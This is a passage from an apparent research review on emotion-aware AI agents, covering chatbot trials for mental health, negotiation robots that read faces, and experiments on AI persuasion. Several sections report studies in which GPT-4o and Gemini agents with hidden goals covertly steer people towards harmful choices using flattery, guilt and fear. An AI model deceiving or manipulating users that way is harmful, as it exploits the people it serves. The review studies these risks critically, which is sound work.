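If the network estimates the student's vulnerability correctly, the temperature is about 0.61, so the reply will be more predictable than one for a less vulnerable user. The agent also writes four other replies at fixed temperatures. Four small models then score each reply from 1 to 5 on different qualities, and the agent sends the one with the highest total:

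*U* = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

In the bank-letter example, suppose the reassuring reply scores 3 for autonomy, 4 for dependency, 1 for coercion and 5 for supportiveness, which gives a total of −0.5. An honest reply with scores of 4, 2, 2 and 4 totals 0.9, so the agent would send it even though it is less comforting and a little pushier.

On 200 test conversations, the method averaged 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the same language model with ordinary training on good replies. Lower coercion accounted for 0.20 of the 0.25-point improvement. The dependency score barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.30. The care signal's contribution is uncertain, because the reply written at the temperature the signal sets did worse than ordinary training when used alone, and the agent chose that reply in only 17% of cases.

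The same four models choose the reply and grade the result, which favours the method. In a more independent but very small check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14. The researchers generated all the conversations from templates. The dependency score rates only how a single reply reads, so it can detect a sentence that invites constant reassurance-seeking but not whether a user has stopped contacting family.

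Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a firmer limit, under which an agent could pursue engagement only while its expected emotional and ethical harm stayed below a set threshold. They have not tested the idea, and applying it would still require measuring the harm.

### Simulated patients

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm by having simulated patients talk to real products. They built three patients for each of three conditions: depression, delusions and psychosis. Each patient started from a diagram used in cognitive behavioural therapy to describe how a person thinks. The researchers took the diagrams from a collection curated by clinical psychologists and added symptoms and a medical history. GPT-4o then played each patient.

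The patients talked to four popular characters on the companion platform Character.AI, in two conversational styles that the platform calls Meow and Roar. Each patient had eight conversations with each character in each style, which makes 576 in all. Another model changed the subject when a topic ran out and steered towards sensitive matters that might expose unsafe replies. GPT-4o completed a clinical questionnaire as the patient before and after each conversation, the second time with the conversation to refer to. The share of conversations after which the patient's score had worsened was:

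| Condition | Meow | Roar |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The paper's summary reports deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations, but that is the lowest of these six figures, and their average is about 59%. However, the paper counts any increase in score as deterioration, even a single point. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians regard a rise of at least 5 points as meaningful. In the Roar style, 10.4% of conversations caused a rise that large. The rate was highest for the character of a domineering chief executive, at 29.2% (7 of 24 conversations).

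The other characters were a demon, the Joker and a sadistic villain, so these results provide little evidence about agents designed for support. The study also had no neutral conversation partner for comparison. Delusion scores rose after almost every conversation, perhaps because discussing a delusion at all was enough to raise GPT-4o's self-reported score.

Qiu and colleagues then tested a safeguard called EmoGuard. After every three turns, one part of the system checks for distress, another checks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests how to continue. A manager component combines their output into advice for the character, out of the user's view. After each full round of testing, the system can update its instructions using conversations that went badly.

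The researchers tried EmoGuard on two of the riskier combinations of character and style. The share of conversations in which the depression score rose by at least 5 points fell from 9.4% to zero with the chief executive, and from 4.2% to zero with the demon. But elsewhere the paper gives starting rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same combinations, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Making a cruel character gentler probably helps, but the researchers tested EmoGuard only on the same kind of simulated patient they had used to find the problem.

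The simulated patient is a weak substitute for a real one. The depression questionnaire asks about problems such as poor sleep and loss of appetite over the previous two weeks, which a simulated patient hasn't lived through. Its second score is GPT-4o's guess, based on the conversation, at how the person in the description would answer. That score is another estimate of emotional state, and it can't be checked against a real person's feelings.

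Making the simulated seekers sound more realistic wouldn't solve this. Human judges found Kim and colleagues' simulated seekers at least as natural as real ones. Yet when the researchers had a language model estimate how much distress remained after a conversation, its estimates correlated at only 0.345 with what real seekers had reported.

Simulating distressed users also can't show how often an agent harms patients, or whether a safeguard prevents relapse or suicide. A developer could simulate six months of nightly chats to study dependence, but a language model would generate the user's behavior, including any withdrawal from other people, which is what the study was meant to measure. Measuring these outcomes requires trials that follow real users for weeks or longer.

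## Single-session experiments with people: bargaining and advice

Experiments with people can measure what simulations leave out, although most are a single session of about an hour or less. Some varied the emotion the agent displayed, others varied how it read the person, and others varied its aim, so they support different conclusions about emotion. If only the aim varied, a bad outcome shows that the agent could mislead people, but not that reading their emotions helped it do so.

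### Displaying anger to get concessions

*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) describes an early experiment in which people negotiated over several issues with a computer agent that expressed anger, happiness or neither. It showed the emotion in text or on a face. De Melo and colleagues told participants they were dealing with a computer, so no effect could depend on mistaking it for a person. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* cites the experiment, along with earlier work by van Kleef and colleagues, as evidence that expressing anger in a negotiation leads the other side to compromise.

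According to *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations*, the usual explanation is that anger suggests a party has high aspirations and won't agree without concessions. The paper notes that most of this research used issues with no moral or sentimental weight for the people involved. A customer who believes a shop knowingly sent a torn sofa may respond to anger differently.

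*The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011) also found that emotional displays influence people mainly by giving them information. People negotiated with several agents and then chose one to trust with some of their resources. Among the agents that displayed emotion, people generally preferred those whose expressions matched how the agents had bargained. Emotions that added no useful information had little influence on people's decisions during the negotiations.

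These results make it plausible that an agent can gain by looking angry, at least when the issue is impersonal and the anger fits its offers. The experiments tested the emotion an agent displays, so they don't show that an agent gains by knowing how the person feels.

### A robot that learns each person's face

Keskin and colleagues came closer to testing whether reading emotion helps. In their experiment, 66 university students in Türkiye negotiated with a small humanoid robot about a holiday that each student would supposedly share with a stranger. The two sides had ten minutes to agree on a destination, accommodation, events and season, and both scored zero if they failed. Each student ranked the options beforehand, and the software set the robot's preferences so that every session offered the same range of possible deals.

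Every student negotiated twice, with a five-minute break in between. In one session, the robot read faces with a fixed network trained on a general collection of faces. In the other, it used a version that had adapted to the student during a six-minute practice negotiation about groceries and kept adapting as they bargained. About half the students had the fixed version first. The robot followed the same bargaining rules in both sessions, so the experiment compares two ways of reading faces. It had no sessions in which the robot bargained without reading the student's face.

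The robot's target for its next offer combines a schedule tied to the deadline with the emotion rule given earlier:

target = *t*² × schedule + (1 − *t*²) × behaviour

Here *t* runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the deadline. "Schedule" is the target based on the time remaining, and "behaviour" is the value of the robot's last offer, adjusted for the person's emotion and for changes in the person's offers.

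Suppose the session is half over, so *t*² is 0.25. The robot's last offer was worth 0.80 to it, the schedule also gives 0.80, and the other side's offers haven't changed. The robot's measure of how responsive the person is stands at 0.5. With an emotional signal of +0.4, the calculation is:

behaviour = 0.80 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.90

target = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.875

With a signal of −0.4, the behaviour term is 0.70 and the target is 0.725. The robot therefore demands more when the person's mood seems to be improving and concedes more when it seems to be worsening.

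However, "mood" only loosely describes what the signal measures. The robot plots valence and arousal on a plane centred on the person's own average so far. The size of the signal depends on how much the latest reading has changed in its angle around that centre and its distance from it. The signal is positive if the changes in valence and arousal add up to zero or more.

Suppose a person's valence falls from 0.6 to 0 while their arousal rises from 0 to 0.8. The reading has turned a quarter of a circle, half the maximum, which counts as 0.5. Its distance from the centre has grown by 0.2, which the rule divides by √2 to give 0.14. The size of the signal is √(0.5² + 0.14²), or about 0.52, and its sign is positive because −0.6 + 0.8 is above zero. This person has become less pleased and much more agitated, perhaps because they are worried about losing the deal. Yet in the example above, the robot's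 target would rise from 0.80 to about 0.90.

The rule can therefore make the robot hold out against someone who is growing anxious. The adapting version may rarely have done this, because its estimates of valence and arousal rose and fell almost together within a session (average correlation 0.88), so it would seldom have registered someone as both less pleased and more agitated. But such a close match also makes it doubtful that the two estimates measured different things.

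These were the average results:

| Outcome | Fixed reader | Adapting reader |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's utility | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Student's utility | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Share of the student's moves that were concessions | 28.1% | 37.4% |
| Share of the robot's moves that were concessions | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Rounds needed to agree | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| "Considered my emotional state" (out of 5) | 3.09 | 3.44 |

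The robot's gain and the rise in students' concessions were statistically significant, but the changes in students' utility and in the number of rounds were not. The robot's gain was small, at 0.022 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). On the utility scale of the shop with the torn sofa, that is worth €11 of a €400 refund.

It is also unclear how the robot made this gain. Students conceded more often, but a statistical test gave no evidence that the extra concessions accounted for it. The concession rate does not reflect the size of each concession, so a student could make several tiny ones and still get a good deal.

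The students' ratings are more worrying than the €11 because they suggest that people may feel better understood by an agent that is getting slightly more from them. The students thought the adapting robot took more account of their emotions. They also found it more convincing and better at working out their preferences, although it inferred them the same way in both sessions. Keskin and colleagues suggest that people credit an agent that seems responsive with other abilities too. These comparisons are exploratory, and each quality was rated with only one question.

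### How much the robot's results depend on the order

The order in which students met the two versions seems to matter a good deal. The share of students' moves that were concessions was:

| Order of the two versions | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting, then fixed | 38.8% | 22.1% |
| Fixed, then adapting | 34.5% | 36.0% |

Nearly all of the overall difference comes from students who met the adapting version first and then conceded much less to the fixed one. In the other order, the rate hardly changed. In first sessions alone, which no earlier negotiation with the robot about a holiday could have influenced, the gap is about 4 percentage points, and the robot's utility was 0.75 with the adapting version and 0.74 with the fixed one. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, although splitting the students this way leaves much less data.

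Students may become tougher with practice, and the adapting version may have offset that. Alternatively, bargaining with the adapting version may have made students less willing to concede the next time. The second explanation would be a problem for a shop that wants repeat customers, but the results fit both explanations. The difference between the orders could also be partly due to chance, since only the number of rounds differed reliably by order.

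The researchers also didn't check whether the adapting version estimated emotions more accurately. Its arousal estimates were higher on average and varied much more, but the researchers didn't compare either version's estimates with what the students said they felt. The adapting version also learned from labels supplied by the fixed network. It could smooth those labels and group them by person, but it had no independent information about anyone's feelings. The robot may have done better with the adapting version because it estimated students' emotions more accurately, or because the estimates happened to suit the bargaining rule.

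Keskin and colleagues suggest comparing their rule with one that ignores emotion, which would show whether reading faces helps the robot. They warn that such an agent could detect fatigue or frustration and press harder when a person is vulnerable. They recommend asking for consent and telling people how the system uses their faces.

### What emotions predict in people's own negotiations

Most shop agents have only text to work with. Jonathan Gratch's group at the University of Southern California has studied how well the emotions in written messages predict the result when two people negotiate. No agent took part, so the research tests whether information about these emotions would be useful to one.

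*Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,030 chats in which 846 Americans divided up camping supplies, the same collection that NegotiationToM later drew on. Afterwards, the participants rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked the other person. The researchers wanted an agent to predict these ratings because a negotiator who takes too much can win the deal but annoy the other side.

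The researchers measured emotion by counting emoticons and words from lists of emotional vocabulary, and by using a language model trained on tweets. Only about 15% of messages contained an emoticon, and nearly 80% of those included a happy one. People used happy emoticons for small talk and agreement, but sometimes also to accompany a strict offer, which an agent would misread if it took the emoticon as a sign of satisfaction.

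*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* reports that, in a later analysis of campsite chats, recognised anger predicted satisfaction but explained only about 5% of the differences between people.

Emotions predict outcomes much better in disputes. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* analyses 2,025 online role-plays of the argument over a sports jersey, which a dispute-resolution specialist helped design to provoke strong feelings. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3 for reaching their goals, but 19% of the disputes still ended without agreement, compared with 3% of the campsite negotiations. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most self-reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least.

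The researchers had GPT-4o divide each message's emotional content among six emotions and a neutral category, taking account of the conversation so far. Averaged over a dispute, these scores explained about 27% of the differences in how people felt about the outcome, the process, the relationship and themselves. For buyers' feelings about fairness and about the relationship, the figure was nearly half. Scores from the model trained on tweets explained 11% overall. That model labelled "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as fear. Much stronger models now exist, so a current shop agent could probably do at least as well as GPT-4o did.

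Buyers usually began angrier than sellers, whether or not they later reached agreement. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers responded to the buyers' anger with their own, and both sides became angrier. Sellers in resolved disputes mostly stayed calm, and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also expressed more compassion at the start, and buyers tended to return it.

This complicates the lesson from the early experiments with computers that expressed anger. The paper argues that anger leads to compromise when people are negotiating a new deal, but to retaliation when they are in a dispute within an existing relationship. One reason is that the parties to a dispute are already tied to each other, whereas a buyer who can't agree with one car dealer can go to another. The customer with the torn sofa is in a dispute, so if the shop's agent shows anger to save €50, the customer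 may complain to the bank. The shop might do better with an agent that recognises the customer's anger and doesn't return it.

The records can't establish that, though, because nobody assigned sellers to be calm or angry. Some buyers may have been reasonable, which both kept the seller calm and led to the agreement. Also, the scores that predicted people's feelings so well covered whole conversations, including the final messages. An agent would have to predict those feelings early enough to change what happened next.

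### Advice from an agent with a hidden aim

Other experiments have tested agents that give advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people recruited in China and through an international platform discussed purchases or personal difficulties with an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the agents were secretly trying to lead participants towards a bad choice.

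Each participant received three invented situations from one of the two areas. One of the personal situations was a serious disagreement with a close friend, with four options: talk it over and listen to the friend's side, withdraw from the friendship, confront the friend and let out all the anger, or take the blame. The researchers regarded the first as best, drawing on research into how people cope with stress, and the rest as harmful. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

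A neutral agent had instructions to help the person find the most suitable option. A second agent's instructions were to steer people away from it while appearing neutral. This agent was told that it would earn 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular harmful option (the confrontation, in the case of the friend), 50 points for another harmful option, and none for the best one. A third agent had the same scoring system and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. These are the shares of decisions that changed for the worse or for the better:

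| Type of decision | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Financial, harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

For harmful financial shifts, the table lists 28.3% for the neutral agent and 61.4% for the agent with only a hidden aim, while the paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%. The table uses the figures from the results section and the supplement, where the percentages for the possible outcomes add up to 100%. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

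A "harmful shift" includes a move from one harmful option to another, so some of these people had started with a harmful choice. The ratings are a more direct measure of the influence. On emotional decisions, with the agent that had only a hidden aim, the average rating of the option it secretly promoted rose from 5.75 to 7.19. With the neutral agent, the average rating of that option fell slightly, from 6.11 to 5.82.

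Few participants seem to have noticed the agent's hidden aim. In comments on the emotional conversations, 8% of those whose agent had a hidden aim mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, as did 10% of those whose agent also had tactics and 3% of those with the neutral agent. For purchases, the figures were 13%, 29% and 0%. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about suspicion directly, so more people may have had doubts. Still, 86% of those who got emotional advice from the agent with only a hidden aim called it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral agent.

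This is good evidence that an agent's objective can harm the person it is advising. It also fits accounts of manipulation that stress hidden influence, because participants couldn't know what the agent was trying to achieve. It is less clear what this shows about emotion.

### Whether considering emotions or adding tactics helped

Sabour and colleagues say in their methods section that both manipulative agents reasoned about a person's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, but in the prompts they published, only the agent with tactics is told to consider the person's emotions and point of view. If those prompts are complete, the comparison between the two agents is a rough test of whether such an instruction helps an agent manipulate people, and it shows no benefit.

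The result offers little reassurance. Each group made between 111 and 123 emotional decisions. If these are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the extra instructions runs from about 13 percentage points fewer harmful shifts to about 12 points more. The true interval is wider because each person made three decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial increase in harmful shifts. The agent with only a hidden aim may also have detected people's emotions without being told to.

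There was also little emotion for either agent to read, because participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, with a problem that the researchers had written. All three agents, including the neutral one, received a description of the participant's personality, so the experiment also can't show what difference that description made.

In emotional conversations, 46% of the agent's replies tried to link the hidden option with pleasant feelings, for instance by inviting the person to imagine how happy it would make them. Another 15% used charm or flattery, 5% used guilt and 0.3% used urgency. An agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of someone's emotional state to tell them that they are clearly very thoughtful, since it can say that to nearly anyone.

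Flattery may therefore have contributed to the harmful shifts, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. No group received a flattering agent that was meant to help, and the agent without the list of tactics was just as harmful. The design does isolate the combined effect of the hidden aim and the instructions that came with it.

### Policy, money and health

The agents in that experiment were told to manipulate people, but a company might give its agent only a commercial goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases in a study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

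Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. For some participants, it was also told to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, it was told not to deceive people or invent facts. A comparison group read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

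Among people who at first leaned against the side being promoted, these proportions changed sides:

| Topic | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had its largest effect on investments. It also affected what people did with real money, or money they believed was real. People could stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, and 52% of those who had read the cards did so, compared with 60% and 62% of those who had talked to the two versions of the model. On public policy, people who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition (39% and 40%, compared with 34%), but donations did not differ reliably.

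In health, the model did no better than the cards unless it had instructions to manipulate. This may be partly because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on other topics. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safety training.

Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with cards, which makes its influence hard to interpret. A person can ask a chatbot to explain a fund and get an answer that fits their concern, which a card can't offer. Some of the gain may come from this advantage, which an honest adviser would also have. Sabour and colleagues avoided this problem by including a neutral agent. Akbulut and colleagues also count any change in the promoted direction, whether a good argument or a manipulative one caused it.

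Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, for example, they were more likely to commit to an action, even though fewer of them had strengthened their original belief. Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their beliefs about a policy and to donate. Because these comparisons combine everyone in a country, including those who saw only cards, they show that people in different places respond differently to the tasks, but not that the model was more persuasive in one country than in another. A developer still shouldn't assume that a test in one country applies in another.

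### Appeals to fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to count manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the model in the conversation was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. This made little difference to the outcome, as 49% of people changed sides with those instructions and 46% without them. As in the advice experiment, giving the model an aim mattered more than telling it to use particular tactics.

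People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt, the two techniques that most obviously play on feelings, were less likely to change their minds or do what the model encouraged. People were more likely to do so when the model blamed another group or made them doubt the information around them. An agent that frightens people may put them off, but the model may also have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

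The counts are uncertain. The judge did well on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones its accuracy against human labels was only 57%. The analysis also didn't cover timing. An appeal to fear might work much better on someone the model has correctly identified as anxious than on people in general, but the researchers didn't test whether the model had correctly identified anyone's emotional state.

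### Separating the estimate from the aim

An experiment could separate these influences by varying the agent's aim and its information independently. Some customers would negotiate refunds with an agent working for the shop, while others would get advice from an agent working for them. In each group, half of the agents would receive an estimate of their own customer's emotional state, and half would receive another customer's estimate. The swapped estimates would include just as many anxious and angry labels and make the agents vary their behaviour just as much, but would contain no information about the person in the conversation.

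If the shop's agent got better deals with the correct estimates than with the borrowed ones, the accuracy of its reading would explain the difference. If it did equally well with both, the gain would have to come from something else, such as its aim or the change of tone itself. Adding an agent that praised every customer in the same way would help show how much flattery can do without any estimate. The researchers would also have to ask customers how they felt, to check that the estimates were usually right.

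Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each of the two groups being compared, with one decision from each person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful decisions from 42% to 52%. That is more people than the advice experiment had in total, but far fewer than Google DeepMind recruited.

Running the experiment on the people who might be most affected would be much harder. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness and explained the deception to all participants afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to measure it, and they list mental health and companionship among the areas that still need testing. These precautions are right, but they mean that the experiments include hardly anyone as distressed as a person who writes to a support app in the middle of the night.

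## Trials lasting weeks: benefit, attachment and dependence

Longer trials have enrolled people who are unwell, with clinicians ready to step in. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that a laboratory at Dartmouth College in the United States has been developing since 2019 using therapist-patient dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

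### Relief from symptoms, with staff on call

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users with themselves at the start, so they probably overstate the app's effect. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. For example, if depression scores fell from 20 to 10 with an app and from 20 to 16 on a waiting list, the app would account for 6 points, a reduction of 30% rather than 50%. Therabot users did improve significantly more than people on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks.

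Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show which part of the treatment helped. The daily prompts, the sense of being looked after and the expectation of getting better may all have contributed, so Heinz and colleagues call for a trial that compares Therabot with an active alternative. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a therapist. They spent about six hours with it on average, and wrote more at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

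When Therabot detects signs of suicidal thinking, it shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The trial also relied on staff, who intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At that rate, an app with a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety interventions in the same period. Providing these would be difficult for a service meant to reach people who can't find a therapist. Heinz said that no generative agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) described Therabot as still in beta testing, with more trials finishing or about to start. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to release it.

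A larger trial in Israel compared an agent with another treatment, which the Therabot trial did not do. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to twelve weeks with an agent called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, students using Kai improved by 2.17 points more than those in group therapy and 2.15 points more than those on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did almost nothing for anxiety in this trial, so Kai's advantage over it is not strong evidence that Kai can match good therapy. Kai also reduced depression by 2 points more than the waiting list on a 27-point scale, but it made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

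Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more. But the bond may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers couldn't assign it and people who feel better may rate an agent more kindly. ConsultantLive (2026) also lists Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, so she has an interest in the result. Kai, like Therabot, had human backup. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, a human team is available at all hours and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress.

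It is unclear how much a therapeutic design adds to a chatbot's benefit. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built around solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than assessments alone did, and the difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant. The pilot was too small to show that they work equally well.

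Trials taken together show a modest and uncertain benefit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect size of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). They estimated that the true effect in a new setting might fall anywhere from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. This range is wide partly because the trials had little in common. One put a chatbot into an online English course, and another used ChatGPT to answer patients' questions before knee surgery.

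*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a reduction in depression of 0.40 across ten studies but no effect on anxiety across eight (0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.15). The improvements in anxiety with Therabot and Kai may therefore not be typical.

Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots offering mainly company or emotional support reduced symptoms more than those that helped with specific tasks. This finding comes from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain it. If the emotional support does explain it, some of the benefit may come from the same behaviour that makes people attached to the chatbot.

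### What happened to heavy users

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked for harm by giving every participant ChatGPT and varying how they used it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and a separate analysis of conversations on the public platform. The researchers asked 2,539 recruits to use a special account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study.

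The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

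By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so these changes could have had other causes, such as the time of year. Phang and colleagues also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot.

That adjustment can produce an apparent effect that doesn't exist. Suppose voice doesn't change anyone's loneliness but is more fun to use than text. People of average loneliness might then talk to the chatbot for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type to it for that long. Among these hour-a-day users, the voice group would be less lonely even though voice had helped nobody. Randomly assigning people to voice or text makes the full groups comparable, but not the heavy users within them.

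The October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of any randomised condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the earlier analysis, the heaviest users socialised less by the end, became more dependent and used the chatbot more problematically.

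The causes of this pattern are uncertain. Using a chatbot may take time away from friends, or people who are drifting apart from their friends may turn to a chatbot. Something else, such as losing a job, could lead people both to use a chatbot more and to see friends less. People who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, which suggests that at least some of the difference existed before the trial. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they had no baseline for either.

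A smaller randomised study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant average effect of a companion chatbot on their social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that seeing the chatbot as human contributes to this influence, but they did not randomly vary how human it seemed.

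### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They changed the model's activations to adjust how relationship-seeking it was. Kirk also led the work on socioaffective alignment, and this study tests one of the main concerns of that work, that an agent can change what people want from it.

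The researchers first had language models write thousands of paired replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking: it might joke, express feelings, claim personal experiences or show an interest in staying close to the user. The other was formal and distant. They then trained a list of numbers called a steering vector, *v*, to be added to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B:

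new activations = old activations + *λv*

The dose, *λ*, is the number that multiplies *v* before it is added to the model's activations, so at a dose of 0 the model behaves as usual. Training adjusted *v* so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. If one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in *v* is 0.4, a dose of +0.5 changes the activation to 2.2 and a dose of −1 changes it to 1.6.

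The researchers steered the model instead of simply telling it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked the model to change its style partway through, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that had only been instructed shifted by about 4. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose steadily with the strength of the steering, and its replies remained coherent.

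In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to:

- one of five doses, from −1 to +1;
- either emotional and personal topics or debates about government policy;
- a model that remembered earlier conversations or one that didn't.

About 91% of participants stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the studies.

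The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. These are averages over the month, except for interest in future AI companionship, where the difference is from the end of the month. "Warm" combines the two positive doses and "cold" the two negative ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus policy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
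| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Interested in future AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People therefore enjoyed the warm models more without finding them more useful. In the first session, they rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because they had come to like the cold models better. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations therefore measure the appeal of warmth when it is strongest.

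The main measure of attachment was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. Distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. Across all the models, it rose by 1.92 points a week, with an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of *λ*. That implies a rise of about 2.5 points a week at the highest dose and 1.3 at the lowest. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on, particularly by the warmer models.

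Most of the rise in sadness, however, came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly reflect the end of an enjoyable routine (93% said they had enjoyed the study). The study also compared warm models with cold ones, so it doesn't show that a warm model creates more attachment than an ordinary one would.

### Why moderate warmth had the most effect

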